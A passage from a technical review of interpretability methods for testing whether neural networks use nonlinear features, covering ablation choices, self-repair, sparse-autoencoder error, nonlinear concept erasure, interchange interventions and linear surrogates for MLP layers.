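Replacing the nonlinear part with zero is the same as replacing it with its mean, since g averages to zero. In the network that reads h₃, resampling replaces ab with an unrelated +1 or −1, which gives an error of 2, compared with 1 for mean replacement. A researcher who finds a loss with mean replacement should check how much of it remains with the best constant. If there is no loss, they don't need to optimise the constant, since the best one can't do worse than the mean.

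Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that each of these methods tests only a single point. They place the replacements on a scale λ where, for a pair of inputs with opposite answers, λ = 1 is the component's original value, λ = −1 is its value on the opposite input, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. Zero and mean ablation land at different points on this scale for different inputs, so their results mix effects at different values of λ. The researcher can apply the same idea to g by running the network on b + Wz + λg(z) + e for several values of λ and plotting the output. In the example, the first network's output is λab, a straight line through zero, while the second's is constant.

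### Activations the network has never met

The vector (1, 1, 0) never occurs naturally in the example layer, because the third entry is always +1 or −1. Suppose the recomputing network has an extra unit, so that its output is

|h₁ + h₂| − 1 + 4·ReLU(½ − |h₃|)

The last term is zero on every natural input, and the third entry does not affect the output. When mean ablation sets h₃ to zero, the last term rises to 2 and every answer is wrong. The loss increases because the edit activates a normally inactive unit, not because the network uses g. Resampling does not increase the loss, because it keeps h₃ at +1 or −1. Neither does replacing h₃ with the optimal constant, since any value of at least ½ or at most −½ keeps the unit inactive. Agreement between replacement methods is therefore better evidence than a large loss under one of them.

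*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate hidden circuits, and the network can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

One safeguard is to measure how far the edited vector lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score another model's answers), does this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags an edit if the distance exceeds 2, and treats a flagged edit as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score. This rule can't distinguish a genuine effect from a spurious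 one, because both can be large.

Liu and Chen (2026) tested such distances in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but unusual activations could trigger them. Liu and Chen then made about 1.4 million interventions meant to change the model's answer, and switched the pathways off to find the false successes, which had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified false successes with an AUC of 0.21–0.46, worse than chance, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUC of 0.32 in one setting and 0.82 in another.

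Their alternative limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test detected false successes with an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their natural range. The AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Resampling g can create a similar situation, since (1, 1, −1) contains only natural values in an impossible combination.

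It is less clear how common the problem is in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal. These figures cover interventions that produced an expected answer, so they don't show how often a loss after an ablation is spurious, which matters more for removing g.

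### Later layers that make up for the damage

The opposite error is also possible. A network may use g, but its later layers may compensate when g is removed and so hide the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual questions. They ablated an attention layer by resampling its output, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, the attention in layer 20 contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and could otherwise have explained the compensation.

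In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later layers have made up the other 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct word's logit.

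They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which rescales activation vectors to a standard size. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Among the words where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, removing the head's output shortened the vector on about 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Subtracting g likewise always reduces the average squared length of h, because g averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the other two parts. In the example layer the length falls from √3 to √2, and rescaling to the original length would enlarge the two remaining entries by 22%.

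Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, and that nothing switches on after the ablation. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit, and a later one, a counterweight, always subtracts a third of what the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first component reduces both contributions to 0, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, and the counterweight appears to have repaired a loss of 1.

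Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true/false questions in four language models. If the account is right, a later component's contribution should change linearly with the dose λ, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later directions that the ablated components could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variance in contributions at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten attention heads in GPT-2 small that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence for standing counterweights is good, but the claim of a single explanation goes too far. It rests on two narrow tasks, and for the true/false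 questions the researchers had selected directions that write words for truth and falsehood. The intermediate doses also can't rule out other smooth curves.

Two other results partly fit standing opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, even without ablation. Doubling the previous layer's output strengthened the reversal, and the relationship was close to linear. But when the researchers removed that output entirely, the next layer often began to add in the same direction, which looks more like active compensation, though they caution that this may be a separate mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed,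 one by one, ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copied words gradually stopped suppressing them.

Both kinds of response can make g look less important than it is in the intact network, so a small drop in performance without g is weaker evidence than a large one. Measuring the damage at several depths helps. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this for networks that make predictions from tables of data, by comparing the prediction available just after a removed layer with the final one. Removing some layers caused a large immediate drop in performance but almost no final drop, while one model, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover from the removal of early layers. For a nonlinear feature, the researcher could train a probe for it on each later layer of the intact network, then apply these probes during the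 ablated run to see whether the feature disappears and then returns.

### Nonlinear error in sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list all the features in a large language model, so researchers often use the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder's reconstruction error might then seem to be the nonlinear part of the representation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The error is x − S(x), where x is the activation vector and S(x) is its reconstruction. They fitted a linear regression to predict the error from x, and called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

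The regression explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. In middle layers, larger autoencoders with the same number of active directions had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. This suggests that the linear error consists largely of ordinary features that the smaller autoencoders had not learned.

Engels and colleagues tested whether each part of the error affects the model's predictions, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced x with S(x) alone, with S(x) plus the linear error, and with S(x) plus the nonlinear error, and measured the loss in predicting the next word. Restoring either part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more than expected. So the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions, but there is no sign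 that it matters more than linear error of the same size.

This is not evidence that the model computes with nonlinear features, because nonlinear error is a different quantity from g(z). The regression predicts the error from the activations x, whereas g is a function of the features z. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the example layer (a, b, ab) as (a, b, 0). The error is (0, 0, ab), which is exactly g, but a linear regression can predict it perfectly from the third entry of x, so it counts as linear error. Conversely, suppose a layer represents a feature linearly and the autoencoder rounds the feature's weak values down to zero. The error is 0.1 when the feature is 0.1, and 0 when the feature is 1. No linear function of the feature fits this error, so some of it counts as nonlinear even though the model's representation is linear.

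Engels and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error. They tested this on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. Their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise in the reconstructions, but only at 0.14 with noise in the activations. Another of their results is harder to reconcile with this explanation. When they kept the learned directions but found better combinations of them for each input, the total error fell by 3–5% while the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the autoencoder is responsible, the fault must lie mostly in the directions it has learned rather than in how it selects among them.

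Later work hasn't settled what the nonlinear error is. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to autoencoders trained only on clinical text. Their total error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. We would expect this if specialised autoencoders learn more of the missing linear features, whatever the source of the remaining error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, built from autoencoder directions and error terms. The circuit's performance collapsed when the researchers ablated the error terms. But they removed the whole error at once, so the collapse could come entirely from linear features that the autoencoder had missed.

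## Erasing a concept from nonlinear readers

Estimating g(z) requires a list of features, and omitting one can completely hide the nonlinear part. Concept erasure needs labels for only one feature, called the concept. The researcher edits a layer's activation vectors until a given kind of reader can no longer recover the concept, then runs the later layers on the edited vectors. A reader is anything that extracts a feature from activations, such as a probe or a later layer.

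### Removing a concept and measuring the loss

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. They reasoned that if BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, removing the property should make its predictions worse. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, projected the activations onto the directions the classifier ignores, and trained a new classifier on the result. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

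They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its prediction layer, to check that the damage came from losing this property rather than others removed with it. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, since the words were visible in its input.

| Property erased | Accuracy of a linear probe before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions | After restoring the labels |
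|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe can identify phrase starts accurately, yet erasing them did not harm BERT. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six cases are too few to rule out a moderate one. The result for coarse part of speech is convincing, because removing random directions did little damage and restoring the labels repaired the damage from erasure. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because BERT's vectors have 768 entries and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything.

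### Linear erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with h for the activation vector, the edited vector is

h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. From right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, uses P to keep only the directions in which the classes' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from h removes those differences. K classes have at most K − 1 such directions, so erasing the 12 coarse parts of speech takes at most 11 directions, compared with INLP's 264.

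After this edit, every class has the same average vector. This is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear reader can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the activations. LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change of any edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the formula and may not hold exactly on new data.

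*LEACE* also reports an erasure test inside language models that predict the next word. Erasing part of speech caused a large rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect. An older linear method, SAL, raised perplexity significantly more in every model. The extra rise probably comes from damage to other information, so the measured effect of an ablation depends on the eraser as well as the concept.

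### Why a ring survives linear erasure

In the earlier example of two rings with radii 1 and 2 and equally many points on each, the concept is the radius. Both rings have the same mean, so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. INLP stops at its first classifier. Ablation with either method would therefore show no drop in performance, even for a network that relied entirely on the radius, as the puzzle network relied on distance from a centre.

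Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe performs at chance, the model cannot use the information. This is true of a linear probe when everything after the layer is also linear, but not for the rings when a later layer contains ReLUs.

A drop in performance after linear erasure also doesn't prove that the network used a linear code. Suppose the outer ring's centre moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). The averages now differ along the horizontal axis, so LEACE gives every point the same horizontal position and leaves the vertical positions unchanged. These run from −1 to 1 on the inner ring and from −2 to 2 on the outer. A reader that labels a point "outer" whenever its vertical distance from zero exceeds 1 correctly classifies every inner point and two-thirds of the outer ones, or 83% overall. The concept is still largely readable, but a network that computes the radius has lost one of the two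 coordinates it needs, so its performance will drop even if it never used the difference in averages.

### Making the classes indistinguishable

To block every reader, an eraser has to give the edited vectors the same distribution, not just the same average, for every value of the concept. Early attempts used kernels, which measure the similarity of two vectors by, in effect, computing many nonlinear functions of each vector's entries and comparing the results. Erasing a concept linearly from these results only stops readers that take weighted sums of the same functions. *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel have not generalised well to others.

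Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that keeps r dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. For two classes, its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

The similarity is a Gaussian kernel, close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the classes have the same distribution, pairs from different classes are as similar on average as pairs from the same class, so the discrepancy is zero. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions match. A second term in the objective keeps the learned matrix close to a projection. LEOPARD does not remove strong linear signals well, so Saillenfest and Lemberger get better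 results by running LEACE first.

They tested it on GloVe word vectors, on Bias in Bios (about 400,000 biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations), and on DIAL (176,000 tweets labelled with sentiment and with dialect, which stands in for race). On GloVe, a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. The correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The GloVe results are weak evidence about nonlinear codes because the gender labels came from each word's position along a gender direction.

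Erasure was harder on DIAL. Keeping only 15 dimensions lowered accuracy for race from 88.0% to 57.2%, again with chance at 50%, and accuracy for sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered accuracy for race further, to 53.7%, and kept accuracy for sentiment higher, at 73.9%.

The rings show why a projection may not be enough. The outer ring covers a wider range than the inner one on any line we project them onto. The only projection that hides the radius deletes the whole plane, including the angle, which in the puzzle network carried food and sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are inherently limited when the code for a concept is nonlinear.

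Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a nonlinear edit instead. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which they estimate from n inputs as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is high when inputs with similar vectors tend to have similar labels. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent.

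Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. It first trains a small network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. This training also keeps the output dependent on the original vectors and, if the researcher has them, on the labels of a task worth preserving. Obliviator then looks for functions of the encoder's output that correlate with the information to keep but have zero correlation with the concept. The values of these functions become the input vectors for the next round. The vectors can change length because the number of functions depends on how many pass a threshold.

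Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios and two tasks built from tweets. It reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to near chance, whereas on unmodified BERT the best earlier method left it 8 to 12 percentage points above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger report lower figures for the earlier methods. For biographies encoded by BERT, they found that KRaM left accuracy only about 3 points above chance, compared with the 8 points Akbari and colleagues found for the best earlier method. One likely reason is that Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. The accuracy measured after erasure therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers search for a successful probe.

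### Staying among natural activations

An eraser free to move vectors anywhere can push them off distribution, which may hurt the network for unrelated reasons. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, assume that natural activations lie on a manifold, a curved region with fewer dimensions than the full space, and try to keep each edit within it. Each round has three steps:

1. At each vector, compute the gradient of the prediction made by a small nonlinear probe for the concept.
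2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among natural activations, and keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which they vary most.
3. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread.

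Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle layers of 13 language models, giving 39 settings. They also erased 40 facial attributes from image embeddings. For each concept they chose a control, such as profession when erasing gender, and limited how far a probe's accuracy on the control could fall. With a limit of three percentage points, a newly trained nonlinear probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common class by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE, 13.8 after INLP and 4.0 after Obliviator. After MANCE++, the average advantage was zero across the 37 settings where the method stayed within the limit. Without the restriction to natural directions, the same method left an average advantage of 9.8 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings.

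These averages combine very different concepts. Linear methods had already removed sycophancy, while gender was much harder to remove because it correlates strongly with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a limit of one point, and in 12 of them with a limit of five points.

The comparison probably makes the iterative methods look better than they are, because Avitan and colleagues picked the best round using the same test data they report results on. The paper's figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent: one table puts it within the limit in all 39 settings, while another puts it there in only 13, with no remaining signal. The advantage over LEACE is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact ranking of the nonlinear methods is less certain.

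The restriction to natural activations can also prevent erasure. On a thin ring, a point's nearest neighbours lie along the ring, but the gradient of a probe for the radius points across it. If MANCE keeps only the direction along the ring, it can't change the radius. The extra projection in MANCE++ removes too much, because the two rings differ in spread equally in both directions, and removing both deletes the plane. Real activations may fill the gap between the rings, which would make the task easier.

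### Separating the concept from everything else

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid this problem with a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e turns the vector x into z = e(x), and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the concept's value c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives c separately, so z does not have to encode it. On the rings, z could encode only the angle while c supplies the radius. The encoder would then have erased the radius without losing any other information.

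Their guarantee assumes that x is a function of the concept c and of everything else, u, that different pairs (u, c) always give different vectors, and that u and c are statistically independent. If the decoder then rebuilds x perfectly and z is exactly independent of c, no reader of any kind can recover c from z. They also prove that

I(x; z) = H(x | c) = H(u)

I(x; z) is the information z holds about x, and H measures uncertainty. z keeps everything about x except the concept c, which is the most that any representation independent of c can keep. The paper also shows that when reconstruction is imperfect, a small error in rebuilding x implies a small error in recovering u, provided that small changes in x never correspond to large changes in u.

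The theorem describes what follows if training meets both conditions, but doesn't show that training will meet them. Its assumption of independence also fails for the biographies. If 90% of nurses are women, a vector that reveals someone is a nurse also reveals their probable gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure and preservation can't both be perfect in that case, though in a simulation small departures from independence caused only small losses.

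The table shows results for BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first three rows, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three. For the first three rows, always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Edit | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
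| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder does much less damage at a similar level of erasure. On Llama-3.2-1B, it kept about 81% accuracy for profession, but gender accuracy was still around 63%, so the erasure was far from complete.

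### Comparing linear and nonlinear erasure

These methods suggest a way to test whether a network relies on a nonlinear code: erase the same concept from the same layer in two separate runs, once from linear readers and once from nonlinear ones, and compare how much each erasure reduces the network's performance. If the network uses only a linear code, the two reductions should be about the same. If it uses the radius of the rings, linear erasure should not reduce performance, but nonlinear erasure should reduce it a great deal. Nonlinear erasure may also change the vectors more, so each erasure needs a control edit of matching size.

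Elazar and colleagues ran the linear half of this test inside working models, as did *LEACE*. The main experiments in the four papers on nonlinear erasure don't include the nonlinear half. Those experiments train new classifiers on the edited vectors, which shows what a reader could still recover but not what the original model was using. Simai and colleagues did intervene in a working model, Qwen2.5-7B, but they steered it from toxic to non-toxic text instead of erasing toxicity. At one steering strength, this lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.163 to 0.074. They also edited the last layer, whose output goes straight to the model's word-prediction step, so no later layer could read a nonlinear code.

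Some erasers can't be inserted into a model without modification. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix with 768 columns, it takes a vector of exactly 768 numbers, and Obliviator may return a vector of a different length. The eraser must also return vectors in the original coordinates. Shuffling a vector's entries preserves all of its information, but the next layer would then apply its weights to the wrong entries. LEACE, LEOPARD and MANCE all keep the original coordinates.

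The autoencoder's z has the same problem as Obliviator's output, but a researcher could avoid this by using the decoder to replace h with d(e(h), c′), where c′ is a randomly drawn value of the concept. If the autoencoder works perfectly, the new vector is independent of the original concept and looks like a natural activation. On the rings, this would keep each point's angle but give it a random radius. That radius would be wrong for many inputs, so part of any drop in performance would come from spoofing the concept rather than deleting it.

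### Information the network never reads

Even a perfect version of this comparison has a serious flaw, because a strong reader can find information the network never uses. Suppose a layer holds h = (a, b), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1, and the network outputs both numbers unchanged. The product ab counts as a concept in this layer because a nonlinear probe can compute it, even though the network never does.

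Linear erasure of ab changes nothing, since the average vector is (0, 0) whether ab is +1 or −1. Nonlinear erasure has to remove ab completely, so by the formula from Simai and colleagues, at most H(h | ab) = 1 bit of the original 2 can remain. An eraser might keep a and replace b with a random sign, and the network would then get b wrong half the time. This network is entirely linear, but it gives the same result as a network that reads the radius of the rings, in that linear erasure doesn't affect performance and nonlinear erasure greatly reduces it.

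Restoring the label, as Elazar and colleagues did, might not expose the error. If the retrained layers can multiply, they can recover b from a and ab, because a · ab = b. Performance would return to normal, and the researcher would conclude that the network had needed the product.

Restricting the eraser to readers no more powerful than the next layer doesn't help either, because a layer with a few ReLUs could compute ab even though this network doesn't. A larger drop in performance after nonlinear erasure is therefore a reason to look for a nonlinear code, but isn't sufficient evidence that the network uses one.

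### Swapping a concept through a learned map

An interchange intervention tests the more specific prediction that the output should follow the copied value. To swap a nonlinear feature, the researcher needs a map φ that isolates it. For the rings, φ could convert each point to polar coordinates, which separates the radius from the angle in a way no rotation of the plane can. The researcher then copies the radius from another input, keeps the angle, and converts back with φ⁻¹.

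When researchers don't know the right coordinates, they can learn φ. Distributed alignment search, which one of the puzzle's solvers used, starts from a hypothesised algorithm and adjusts φ until swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps that give the predicted output. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps, which assumes that the feature is linear.

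Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.
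- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an invertible map φ that makes every swap between inputs give the output the algorithm predicts, even if the network works nothing like the algorithm.

This is roughly because φ can act as a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variables for that input and store them in separate coordinates. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse map can send that combination to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network give the desired answer, in which case the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

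Sutter and colleagues first tested this on a small network that receives four vectors and reports whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the small network's third layer, but with a reversible ten-layer network as φ, it was close to perfect in all of the small network's layers. When the small network was untrained, the most powerful map still reached over 80% accuracy.

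They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the recipient's name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet powerful maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. These untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

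The theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher can learn such a map from limited data. On the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for a third algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. The learned map for the Pythia task also failed when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences.

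### How powerful the map may be

That failure suggests we could count only maps that work on inputs unlike those used to fit them. Sutter and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation crucial, but it isn't sufficient, since their maps did work on new sentences built from familiar names, even in untrained models.

Sutter and colleagues also draw on an older debate about how powerful probes should be. Researchers in that debate have controlled for how much a probe can memorise, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, or measured how much information is needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues don't think the debate produced a principled answer. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

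In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues tend to see this as support for a linear representation, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

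A study of nonlinear features can't restrict itself to linear maps, because that would exclude the hypothesis it is testing. The researcher can instead choose a simple nonlinear map before seeing the results of any swaps. The radial edits to the puzzle network come close to this, since the solver trained nothing to produce the desired outputs. Those edits are much better evidence than a high score from a ten-layer map. With a more flexible map, the researcher should at least repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network and count only the improvement over that result as evidence about what the trained network computes.

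## Replacing nonlinear layers with linear ones

A researcher can replace a layer with a linear one, rather than edit its activations, and measure how much worse the network becomes. This tests whether the layer's operation has to be nonlinear, not how its inputs encode features. The method needs no labels or list of features, so a researcher can apply it to every layer of a language model.

### Fitting a linear surrogate

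In a transformer, the usual target is the MLP block, which computes

MLP(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as ReLU or its smoother variant GELU. The network adds the block's output to a running total called the residual stream, so replacing the block doesn't change what the stream already contains.

To fit the surrogate, the researcher runs the intact network on many words, records the block's input xᵢ and output yᵢ for each, and finds the W and b that minimise

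Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (Wxᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression. The penalty λ prevents huge weights on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. If the squared deviations of the inputs along a direction add up to s², the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight there by s²/(s² + λ), which is close to 1 when s² is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The rest of the network then runs with Wx + b in place of the block.

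Deleting σ would also leave a linear map, but it would usually approximate the layer less well than the best linear fit. For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, deleting the ReLU gives a line with slope 1. The best-fitting line is 0.5x + 0.40, which explains 73% of the variance in the unit's output. If the mean is 3 instead, the input is positive 99.9% of the time, and a line fits almost perfectly. If the unit computes |x| and the mean is 0, the best line is flat and explains none of the variance. How close a layer is to linear therefore depends on its inputs as well as its weights.

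### Linearising one layer of a language model

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted such surrogates in two GPT-2 and four Pythia language models. Each fit used 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 collection, with λ = 0.01. The table shows how much perplexity rose on other text from the same collection when a surrogate replaced a single MLP block. Layer numbers start at 0.

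| Model | Blocks tested | Cheapest to replace | Most expensive to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
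| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513.2% (layer 0) |

Replacing a middle layer does little harm in the larger models. It worsens performance by 1.6–2.5% for each of layers 2 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium, and by less than 4% for each of layers 7 to 15 in Pythia-2.8B. Balogh suspects that replacement harms Pythia more partly because its attention and MLP work on the same input in parallel, while GPT-2's MLP receives the result of attention. No experiment tests this. Small samples may have exaggerated some of the harm, because Pythia-2.8B's blocks have 2,560 inputs, so each fit had fewer than four tokens per input. In ordinary regression, that would make the error on new data about a third larger than that of the best linear map. Small samples can't explain the whole difference between the families, since replacement also does a lot of harm in Pythia-160M, which has only 768 inputs.

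Linearising a layer may also raise perplexity only slightly because the layer does little. Suppose that replacing a block with its average output raises perplexity by 2%. A linear surrogate that raises it by 1.6% then recovers only a fifth of the block's contribution. If using the average output raises perplexity by 80% instead, the same surrogate recovers 98%. Balogh reports no such comparison, so no measurement supports the paper's claim that surrogates capture over 96% of the MLP's effect in middle layers.

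Single-layer results also don't predict the effect of replacing many layers at once. If replacing each of twelve layers raised perplexity by 3% and the effects were independent, replacing all twelve would raise it by about 43%. When Balogh replaced layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 246%. Part of the difference is probably because each linear surrogate was fitted to the intact network's activations, and its inputs change once other layers are replaced. The remaining nonlinear layers may also be able to compensate for one replaced layer but not for twelve. In either case, replacing layers one at a time overstates how much nonlinearity the network can lose.

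### A gate between the linear and the full block

Balogh also trained a gate for each layer, which reads the block's input and sends each token either to the surrogate or to the full MLP. The simplest gate is a logistic regression, with one weight per input and a constant. To train it, Balogh computed for each token

δ = (loss with the surrogate) − (loss with the full block)

and usually labelled a token as safe for the surrogate if its δ was at or below the median. In GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25–56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

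These percentages can't support the "half" in the paper's title. A median split labels half the tokens as safe even in a layer that needs its nonlinearity for every token. The average share of tokens sent to the surrogate mostly reflects how Balogh trained the gates, since it was between 27% and 44% in all six models even though linearising hurt some far more than others.

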